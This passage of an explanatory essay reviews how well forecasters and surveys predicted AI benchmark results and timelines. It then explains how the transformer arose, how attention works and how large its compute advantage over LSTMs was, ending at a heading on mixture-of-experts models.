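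They had some reason for caution, because the benchmark's makers had found that accuracy on MATH rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. The 50% came from Minerva, a Google language model, after further training on mathematical text. The makers were arguably right that size alone wouldn't be enough, but what was missing was largely data, and a forecaster who expected progress to require a different architecture would have been badly wrong. Steinhardt had been even more pessimistic than the superforecasters, but he did well with the new predictions for 2023 that he published a year later. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

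The largest test of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* dates to June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, who answered questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of them were about what AI systems could do. (QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.)

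| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Surprise | Domain experts' probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

The superforecasters' surprises add up to 15 bits, which would correspond to odds of about one in 33,000 if the four outcomes were independent. But general progress in language models raised all four, so anyone who underestimated that progress would have been wrong four times. The table is still decent evidence of a shared error, but it is closer to evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

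The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their underestimates of AI progress. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Green hydrogen also stayed more expensive than either group expected.

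In the same tournament, individual forecasters did no better over the 38 questions than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals were, but it only weakly beat the no-change rule and didn't beat the trend rule. This doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters should just extrapolate trends.

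But as the Forecasting Research Institute explains, many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts more of the same is nearly always right on such questions. Assuming no change works well for predicting whether some rare disaster will happen within two years, but it doesn't help predict a test score that has just gone from 7% to 50%. The overall average is therefore weak evidence of how these rules would do on fast-moving AI questions.

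The accuracy of extrapolation also depends on which trend one extends. In mid-2021, the available evidence on MATH was one low score and very gradual improvement with model size, so extrapolating would have wrongly suggested slow progress. A year later, extending a straight line through 7% and 50% would have given a perfect score by early 2024, a reasonably good forecast.

The tournament offers little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust, since accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall, although the experts did better on AI.

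### Two surveys of the same milestones

Asking more researchers has not reliably helped either. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine learning researchers about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*. In 2022 she repeated the survey with the same wording and mostly different people. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median answers with what had happened by 2023.

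The 2016 panel did well. Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later, and only *Angry Birds* fell outside the experts' 90% range. The experts had even named 2023 as the year for history essays. The 2022 panel did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range.

That contrast is partly due to when Alexander scored the survey. The earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so in 2023 a forecast could already have proved too pessimistic but not too optimistic. At least three of the nine milestones he counted had been reached before the survey took place, including a win by a poker program in 2019, which the panel expected in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that the question meant something harder.

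The remaining errors are harder to excuse. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and, in the opinion of Alexander's judges, reached five more milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. As with the four tests in the tournament, a single system reached all five, so the five wrong forecasts aren't independent failures.

Alexander suggests that respondents pick a number of years that sounds suitable for a problem that is hard but not hopeless, and give the same number whenever they are asked. If people always answer "in six years" and the event happens six years after the first survey, their first answer will look brilliant and their second foolish. He found that the median milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. This is halfway between keeping the same dates and postponing them by the full six years.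 The forecast date for a program beating the best human Go players, after training on only as many games as they had played, moved 7.5 years later, more than the time between the surveys.

### Dates for human-level AI

The habit is most tempting where nobody has a measurable trend to follow. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 2061. Asking instead about the automation of every occupation, which ought to mean nearly the same thing, raised the median by 77 years, to 2138.

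*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares the earlier figure with a 2023 survey whose median was 2047. It leaves open whether researchers had learned from progress or had fallen back on an old tendency to put human-level AI some 15 to 25 years ahead. The predicted wait had shrunk from 45 years to 24, so they weren't repeating the same interval, but the new one falls within that 15-to-25-year range.

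In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a demanding threshold, a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, and they put 75% of the probability before 2065. The overall median is later than 2050 because it also accounts for the chance that the threshold isn't met by 2100, and a rough interpolation puts it in the late 2050s. Superforecasters had a conditional median of 2047.

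Better benchmark scores don't always bring forecast dates for general AI closer. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to people with a good record, dates have moved later during a period of rapid progress. Its harder question on general AI requires a system that can answer expert questions, pass programming interviews, physically assemble a model from parts and pass a Turing test. The combined forecast was around 2031 in early 2025. By July 2026 it was October 2032, according to the site's list of questions on AGI, so it had moved back nearly as fast as time had passed. This may be reasonable, because people who had expected a small chance of success in 2025 had to move that probability to later years. The assembly requirement may also be holding the date back while language and programming improve quickly.

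### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Newer projects have tried to ask questions that can be scored properly. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the results. Most participants were fairly junior. The group was also unusually bullish about AI progress, with half expecting machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

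| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
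| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than the others. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, only partly because of an outdated starting figure. If respondents had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and tripled it, the fastest annual growth that many of them assumed, they would still have predicted only $19 billion.

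SWE-bench Verified is the exception, because here this optimistic group was too optimistic. Epoch AI's reviewer was slightly puzzled by this and doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but a later audit suggests they may have caused at least part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, out of the benchmark's 500, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84%. This wasn't a strict ceiling, since models had between them solved 87% of the problems at some time, perhaps in some cases by remembering them from training.

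The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more representative project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The panel answers questions every month. The organisers pay participants partly for accuracy and set out in advance how they will resolve each question, whereas earlier surveys often left terms vague enough for both sides of a disagreement to claim they had been right.

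The panel has already been too slow on several benchmarks. In its first surveys, in 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier. It would be strange if that model did worse than 75% on easier problems, so the forecast has almost certainly come true about four years early. (Epoch AI had corrected many faulty problems in the meantime, which made very high scores easier to reach.)

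The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives another example. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. A reader pointed out that the score was based on only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them, though never more than one each. The experts were too pessimistic, but their forecast for 2026 was only three problems below the result.

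They came closer on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which the research organisation METR measures by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the longest tasks a model could do with 80% success would take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. With more than seven months left in the year, the prediction looks too low.

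People can also misread the results of such panels. Murphy's team first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. But the question asked experts to predict what the panelists themselves would say in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* carries a correction saying that the 23% is the share of panelists whom experts expected to choose that description. A person could be 95% sure that progress won't be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it was. The percentages in the 1972 survey can be misread in a similar way, since they are shares of respondents and don't measure anyone's confidence.

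### Which way the errors lean

Forecasters have mostly predicted general intelligence and the disappearance of whole occupations too early, but since 2021 they have mostly predicted benchmark scores too late. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found errors in both directions within a single contest. Of its 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Across these 69, the forecasts had no detectable bias overall, but forecasters had underestimated benchmarks and overestimated computing hardware and the number of new research papers. Errors on economic questions were small enough to be due to chance.

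The hardware result should be read with caution, because some of those questions were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mainly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. Forecasts of spending in the 2022 tournament erred in the opposite direction. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the lower end was out of date within a year.

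Forecasters tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks partly because of how people build them. Researchers want a test that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark start near zero. They barely move at first, and forecasters who extend that trend are too pessimistic. Companies then work on the test because it is prominent. Forecasters expect too much too soon on questions like Hinton's, where a system has to do a whole job reliably and no score tracks how far it has to go. Until everyone agrees that human-level AI exists, forecasts of its date can be shown to be too early but not too late.

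Adding a fixed correction for pessimism would have improved the 2021 forecasts for MATH, but it would have made the forecast for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 worse and the forecast for radiology much worse.

### Hardly anyone asked about architectures

Nearly all of these questions concern what AI will do or when. None of Grace's 32 milestones or the seven measures in Epoch AI's table is about how a system will work internally, so a panelist could have predicted all of those results correctly without knowing whether the systems would be transformers.

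In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), some panelists explained their answers to a question about mathematics by saying that AI would need "entirely new architectures". Nobody asked them to put a probability on that claim, so even if their answers about mathematics prove correct, that won't show whether they were right about architectures.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, made one of the few early forecasts about methods. In 1963 he sorted AI research into logical, heuristic and neurological approaches. He expected "remarkable advances" in the next ten or twenty years from heuristic programs, which use rules of thumb. He didn't expect much that was spectacular from neural networks in that time unless there was a breakthrough in brain science, but he thought they had a long-range future. He was right about neural networks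 in both the short run and the long run. Two years earlier he had also suggested that recognising patterns might need a new type of computer in which no single component has an easily described function, which fairly describes a trained neural network. He gave no probabilities, and one good forecast from an exceptional scientist doesn't show that such forecasts are generally possible.

Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) asked in July 2020 about language modelling in December 2025. By August 2025, 65 people had made forecasts, and their combined probability was 90%. The leading language models in December were still based on the transformer, so the outcome was a surprise of only 0.15 bits. But with four months to go, the August forecast wasn't much of a test. Forecasts from 2020, when the transformer was three years old, would be more informative.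 A related question, whether transformers will lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, stood at 92%.

The remaining 10% in August 2025 seems rather high as the chance that a different architecture would take over within four months. Some of it may have reflected doubt about what counts as "transformer derived", because a model can keep some attention layers and replace others.

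## How the transformer arose and how large its advantage was

When Metaculus asked in 2020 whether transformers would still lead in 2025, the architecture was three years old. In language work it had replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. In 2017 the transformer was clearly better at translating sentences. Later experiments suggest that its advantage also grew with compute, which nobody could have learned from the translation scores.

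### Reading one word at a time

An LSTM reads a text in order. At each word it combines that word, $x_t$, with the state, a list of numbers that holds everything the network has kept of the earlier words:

$$h_t = F(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

A simple recurrent network rewrites its whole state at every word, so information from early words soon fades. The LSTM adds a memory $c_t$ and learned gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at each word:

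$$c_t = k_t\,c_{t-1} + w_t\,g_t$$

Here $k_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and $w_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ to write. Suppose the network has to continue "The keys that the man left on the table". The verb should be plural because its subject is "keys", which is followed by seven more words. If one number in the memory records that the subject is plural, 93% of it survives when its $k_t$ is 0.99 at each of those seven words, but less than 1% survives when its $k_t$ is 0.5.

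An LSTM's gates reduce forgetting but don't make it faster. Like any recurrent network, it has to calculate its states one after another, so a single text leaves most of a graphics processor idle. Engineers can process many texts at once, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many long texts fit.

### Attention as an aid to recurrence

Attention began as a fix for recurrent translation systems. In 2014 these systems used one recurrent network to read an English sentence and another to write the French one. The first network passed the second only a list of numbers, which was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck.

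Their system keeps a separate list of numbers, $h_j$, for every English word. Before it writes French word $i$, a small network scores how relevant each English word is. The system turns these scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and forms a weighted average:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The next French word depends on this average, so the system can draw on different parts of the English sentence at each step. Nobody has to mark which English word corresponds to which French one, because training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the system. To translate "the" in "the man", for example, the system had to choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'". It gave weight to both English words and correctly wrote "l'homme".

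Bahdanau and colleagues tested this on 3,003 English sentences, using BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Their network scored 17.8 without attention. With attention, it scored 26.8 after about the same training time and 28.5 after longer training. The difference was largest on long sentences. One test sentence mentioned a doctor's right to admit patients, "based on his status as a health care worker". The translation produced without attention went wrong halfway through and ended with the French for "depending on his state of health".

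This was a large gain over other neural networks, but Moses, a conventional statistical system, still scored higher, at 33.3, partly because the neural networks were limited to the 30,000 most frequent words of each language. On sentences containing only those words, the attention network scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.2 against 35.6, although Moses was trained on an extra 418 million words of text.

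### Attention without recurrence

Bahdanau's system still read and wrote one word at a time. Some teams tried to avoid this with convolutional networks, which can process all positions at once. But these networks need more operations to connect words that are farther apart. Other researchers used self-attention, which relates the words of a single text to one another, but they mostly combined it with a recurrent network. One exception was a small 2016 model by a team that included Jakob Uszkoreit of Google, who thought attention might be enough by itself.

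He and seven colleagues built the transformer on that idea. It multiplies each word's numbers by three learned matrices, which gives every word a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the model compares its query with the key of every word in the text. The better the match, the larger the share of that word's value in the result. For all words together, with the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

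$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns scores into weights by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

Suppose a model is reading the three words "the river bank" and updating "bank", which could mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. All the numbers in this example are invented. The query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 1), so $d = 4$, and the two entries of each value stand for "water" and "money".

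| Word | Key | Query times key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value (water, money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The result for "bank" is the weighted average of the three values:

$$0.090\,(0,0) + 0.665\,(4,0) + 0.245\,(2,2) \approx (3.15,\ 0.49)$$

The word started with equal values for water and money, and after attention its value for water is much larger. In a real model, the numbers come from training and rarely have such clear meanings.

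Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the keys. Without the division, "river" would get a weight of 0.87 in this example. In the 2017 model, whose keys had 64 entries, nearly all the weight could end up on one word without it, and small adjustments during training would then have almost no effect.

The full model runs eight such operations side by side, each with its own matrices, because a single average blurs different kinds of relation. With only one operation, translation scores were 0.9 points lower than with the best setting. After each attention step, a small ordinary network processes each word separately. The formula doesn't account for word order, so the model adds numbers to each word that encode its position. The part that writes the translation gives later words a weight of zero so that it cannot copy the answer during training.

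### What the design costs

With three words, $QK^T$ is a grid of nine scores. With 1,000 words it has a million, so the work grows with the square of the length. But all the scores can be computed at the same time, and any two words are one step apart. The table compares one layer of each kind for a text of $n$ words, each represented by $d$ numbers (here $d$ is 512). The operation counts ignore constant factors.

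| | Recurrent layer | Self-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that have to follow one another | $n$ | 1 |
| Longest path between two words | $n$ | 1 |
| Operations | $n \cdot d^2$ | $n^2 \cdot d$ |
| Operations for 30 words | 7.9 million | 0.5 million |
| Operations for 10,000 words | 2.6 billion | 51 billion |

Attention takes less computation than recurrence when the text has fewer words than there are numbers representing each word, as was usually the case in translation. It was therefore hardly a drawback in 2017 that attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length. This became a drawback when people wanted models to read whole books, and most later variants of attention try to reduce that growth. "Attention Is All You Need" had already suggested limiting each word's attention to its neighbours, which makes computation grow in proportion to length but means that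 information again needs several steps to pass between distant words.

The gain in parallelism also applies mainly to training. When a transformer generates text, each new word still depends on the words it has just produced, as in an LSTM.

### The translation results

The tests used the same standard collections of translated sentences as earlier work. These are the English-to-German results, with the compute that Vaswani and colleagues estimated for each system.

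| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional system | 25.2 | $9.6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Best earlier single model | 26.0 | $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ |
| GNMT, several models combined | 26.3 | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| ConvS2S, several models combined | 26.4 | $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
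| Transformer, big version | 28.4 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

The base version of the transformer trained in 12 hours on eight processors and beat every earlier system, including those that combined several models. The big version scored almost four points higher than GNMT with the same training compute. The compute figures are rough because the team calculated them by multiplying training time by the estimated speed of each kind of processor.

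The French results were less one-sided. The base version scored 38.1, below every earlier system in the comparison. The big version scored 41.8 according to the paper's abstract and results table, but 41.0 according to its text. Only the higher figure beats the best earlier combination of models, which scored 41.3, but both beat every earlier single model. The big version also used less than a quarter of the compute of the previous best single model.

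The team also tested the transformer on working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, a very different task from translation. With little tuning and only 40,000 training sentences, it scored 91.3, slightly below the best comparable specialised system at 91.7. This was an early hint that the design would be useful beyond translation.

### How people received it

NeurIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews of it, one only a few lines long. The most enthusiastic reviewer called the work "already the talk of the community" and expected it to affect language processing almost instantly. This reviewer found none of the techniques "strikingly novel in themselves", but considered combining them and getting the details right a major achievement. Another reviewer wanted proof that the short paths between words helped with long sentences,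 since the team had argued this without testing it separately.

Specialists saw the transformer's value within months, but as a better tool for turning one sequence into another. Sasha Rush, a Cornell Tech researcher who wrote a popular line-by-line guide to the architecture, recalled in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast that it was obviously useful for translation right away. He didn't think he could have foreseen how important it would become in the rest of machine learning.

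A few people did expect more. "Attention Is All You Need" ended with plans to apply attention to images, audio and video. Around the same time Noam Shazeer, one of its eight co-authors, suggested to Google's executives that the company drop its search index and train a huge transformer instead. Łukasz Kaiser, another co-author, thought this was ridiculous. Outsiders could hardly have been confident when the inventors themselves disagreed this much.

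### What was foreseeable in early 2017

Most of the transformer's parts had already been published. Attention between two sentences dated from 2014 and self-attention from 2016 at the latest. The shortcuts around each layer that make deep networks trainable came from image recognition, and the optimiser was standard. Several teams had already dropped recurrence to make better use of parallel processors, so the motive was public too. Before the transformer, a convolutional system had the best scores for combined models in both languages, though its lead over recurrent systems was tiny. A forecaster could reasonably have seen a good chance that some non-recurrent design would take the translation record by a clear margin within a year or two.

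It was much harder to foresee that attention alone would be enough. Uszkoreit's father, a well-known computational linguist, doubted it. The team's early versions did no better than LSTMs, and the large improvement came only after Shazeer joined and rewrote the code. The enthusiastic NeurIPS reviewer, who had rebuilt the model to check it, found that a simple training procedure seemed to fail on the transformer, though it works well for LSTMs. How the size of the adjustments changed during training also mattered a lot. A researcher who had the right architecture in 2016 and trained it in the usual way might therefore have concluded that it didn't work.

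### Pre-training and scale

A network trained on translated sentences can only translate. The transformer had a wider effect in 2018, when OpenAI and Google trained transformers, the first GPT model and BERT, on large amounts of ordinary text. GPT learned to predict the next word, and BERT learned to fill in missing ones. Each then needed only a little further training for a particular task, such as answering questions. Google began using BERT in its search engine in 2019.

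Other researchers successfully pre-trained LSTMs in the same year, so pre-training didn't require a transformer. But pre-training changed what mattered in an architecture. Unlike translated sentences, which were scarce, ordinary text was almost unlimited. The constraint became how much text a model could process in the available time, which was where parallel training helped most.

In 2020 Kaplan's scaling law gave developers a reason to expect that larger transformers would keep improving, and GPT-3 showed what a very large one could do. The architecture had hardly changed since 2017, so someone who judged its importance by its first results would have been three years too early and would mostly have lacked information about data and scale.

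### Measuring the advantage

The usual way to compare two training methods is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the better one cuts the compute needed for the same performance. People often quote it as a single number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines it as a function $f(C)$. If the old method uses compute $C$, the new one reaches the same performance with $C/f(C)$. For example, if $f(10^{19}) = 50$, a transformer needs $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to match an LSTM trained with $10^{19}$ FLOP.

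To estimate this function, the team trained small language models on web text, using transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the size of the training adjustments separately for each type, trying eight settings at each of eleven model widths. They also built a "retro" transformer, which resembles the 2017 design because it replaces four later improvements with older equivalents.

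Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the team estimated this floor at 1.9. They then fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

$$L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

Ten times as much compute lowers the avoidable part of the loss by about 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. That looks like a small difference, but it accumulates. To match an LSTM trained with compute $C$, a transformer needs compute proportional to $C^{0.067/0.093}$, or $C^{0.72}$. The gain is $C$ divided by that amount, so

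$$f(C) \propto C^{0.28}$$

and every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

Gundlach and colleagues report a 7.9-fold gain at a loss 3.4 above the floor and a 29-fold gain at 2.5 above it. Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gives a gain of about 77-fold. Their survey of earlier work lists estimates of 60-fold by Ho and colleagues and 20- to 50-fold, at around $10^{19}$ FLOP, by Sanderson and colleagues.

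The translation results allow another rough comparison. The base transformer beat GNMT's combined models with about one fifty-fifth of their compute, but combining models is a wasteful way to gain a few points. It beat the best earlier single model with about one sixth of that model's compute. Since it also scored higher in both cases, these ratios understate its efficiency on that task, so an efficiency gain of tens of times is plausible. All of these figures measure the amount of arithmetic, not the time it takes. A transformer does the same amount of arithmetic faster because it can do more of it in parallel, so its practical advantage was larger.

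### The change from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's

Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose benefit depends on scale, the switch from Kaplan's recipe, which favours model size, to Hoffmann's, which increases model size and training text equally. To compare the two, they assumed that Hoffmann's law is correct and calculated how much compute each recipe would need to reach the same loss.

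Their formula gives a factor of 1.0 at about $10^{19}$ FLOP, so Kaplan's advice was practically as good as Hoffmann's at that scale. The factor rises to 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and roughly 7 at $10^{23}$. Kaplan's advice worked well at the scale where his team could test it, but it was inefficient for the larger models companies wanted to train.

This calculation doesn't show how much compute anyone actually wasted, because developers often didn't publish how they had chosen the size of their models.

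### Two changes out of many

The team then added up the progress between 2012 and 2023. At a typical 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, they estimate that the best methods needed 3,360 times less compute than an LSTM. Changing from LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's advice gives a factor of 352, and adopting Hoffmann's advice gives another 3.7. Gains of this kind multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit is to add their logarithms:

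$$\frac{\log_{10} 352 + \log_{10} 3.7}{\log_{10} 3360} = \frac{2.547 + 0.568}{3.526} \approx 0.88$$

These two changes account for 88% of the total on this scale, with 72% from the architecture and 16% from the recipe. Everything else the team included comes to a factor of about 2.6.

The other improvements look larger when tested one at a time. When the team tested the four changes that separate the retro transformer from the modern one, the product of their individual gains was 3.55, but making all four changes at once gave a gain of only 1.33. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse than it did in the Model T, so you would overestimate how much of the progress in cars came from engines.

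The 88% is a share of the total progress that Gundlach's team estimated. Ho and colleagues had put progress over the same years at 22,000 times, which is about 6.5 times what Gundlach's team explains. Better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens may account for some of the difference. The two changes would make up about 72% of the progress Ho and colleagues estimated, but another researcher, Whitfill, has argued that their figure of 22,000 may be roughly ten times too high.

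If the decomposition is approximately right, the apparent speed of progress depends on the baseline architecture. Suppose developers train the same modern kind of transformer every year with steadily more compute. Their methods seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A smooth historical trend in efficiency can therefore come from one invention and steadily more compute, and it doesn't guarantee that another invention is coming.

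### How far to trust the large numbers

The experiments were very small. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest run took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. The estimate for 2017 extrapolates the curves to roughly 100 times that compute, and the one for 2023 to about 65,000 times. Nobody has tested the 2023 estimate by training an LSTM with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

Small errors in the slopes become large when extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, and the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress in every case, so that conclusion is more reliable than any of the multipliers.

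The LSTM's settings may also have held it back. It had only one layer, whereas some of the strongest recurrent translation systems of 2016 were deep. The team tested two layers and found them worse at every size they tried, but this may not hold for much larger models. They also trained the LSTM by passing corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, although the texts were 128 tokens long. The team took these settings from a strong LSTM study of 2017, so the comparison is fair by the standards of the time, but it may not show the best an LSTM can do. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

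There is also evidence against any difference in slope. As Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Bansal and colleagues in 2022 found that changing the architecture or optimiser hardly affected the exponents of scaling laws. Some theoretical work also attributes the exponent mainly to the data. If LSTMs and transformers had the same exponent, the gain would be the same at every scale and might be close to the 7.9 that the team found in small models. The figure of 352 would then be wrong.

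These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bansal's study measured how error falls with more data, not with more compute. Gundlach's team also found that most changes barely affect the exponent. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, and changing the optimiser made little difference to it. The LSTM was the exception, as Droppo and Elibol had reported for speech in 2021. The gap between the LSTM and the transformer is also much larger than the error in the fitted curves. The transformer's advantage therefore probably grew with compute, at least up to the scale of 2017. How far it kept growing beyond that scale is mostly guesswork.

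### What a small test can miss

A design whose advantage grows with compute looks least impressive in the small experiments where researchers usually try new ideas first. The two fitted curves, extended to lower compute, cross at around $10^{13}$ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. No one did serious work at that scale in 2017, but the crossing for the next architecture could be at a scale where researchers do test new ideas, and the better design would then look worse in those tests.

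Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as a transformer at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and its relative efficiency doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. It would match the transformer at $10^{19}$ FLOP and be four times as efficient at $10^{21}$. A university group that tested it only at $10^{18}$ would correctly report that it was worse. Only a group that tested several sizes and compared the slopes of the two scaling curves would have a reason to continue.

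Small tests can also overstate a method's value. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 response to Gundlach's results, cites work on filtering training data, which seems to help small models but become harmful with enough compute. So a poor result in a small experiment is little reason for hope, since many designs that do badly at first also do badly later.

Forethought expects scale-dependent improvements to become easier to find as budgets grow. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a margin that would be hard to miss, whereas in 2017 the design needed careful tuning to get ahead. Forethought also thinks Gundlach's team may have underestimated how common such improvements are. The team credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with a constant twofold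 gain. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP, with the gain still growing in both. The two studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, even though researchers can test mixture-of-experts models directly on modern hardware.

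## What would count as a successor to the transformer, and the candidates

Mixture-of-experts models raise a problem of definition as well as measurement. Gundlach's team treated them as improved transformers, but someone else could reasonably call them a new architecture. Anyone who predicts or bets on the transformer's replacement has to decide how much change makes an architecture new.

### Three tests

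A design passes the attention test if it relates the positions in a text to one another without attention. It passes the scaling test if the resources it needs or the results it achieves scale differently from a transformer's. For example, its computation might rise more slowly as the text gets longer, or its error might fall faster as training compute increases. It passes the displacement test if developers use it instead of transformers in leading systems.

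The transformer passed the equivalent of all three tests when it replaced the LSTM. It had no recurrence, its advantage probably grew with compute, and leading language work switched to it within a few years. Later candidates are rarely so clear. The LSTM itself passes the attention test, and its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but nobody would call it the transformer's successor. Displacement is closest to what people usually mean by "successor", but we can observe it only afterwards, and only if developers publish what their systems contain.

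### Mixture-of-experts

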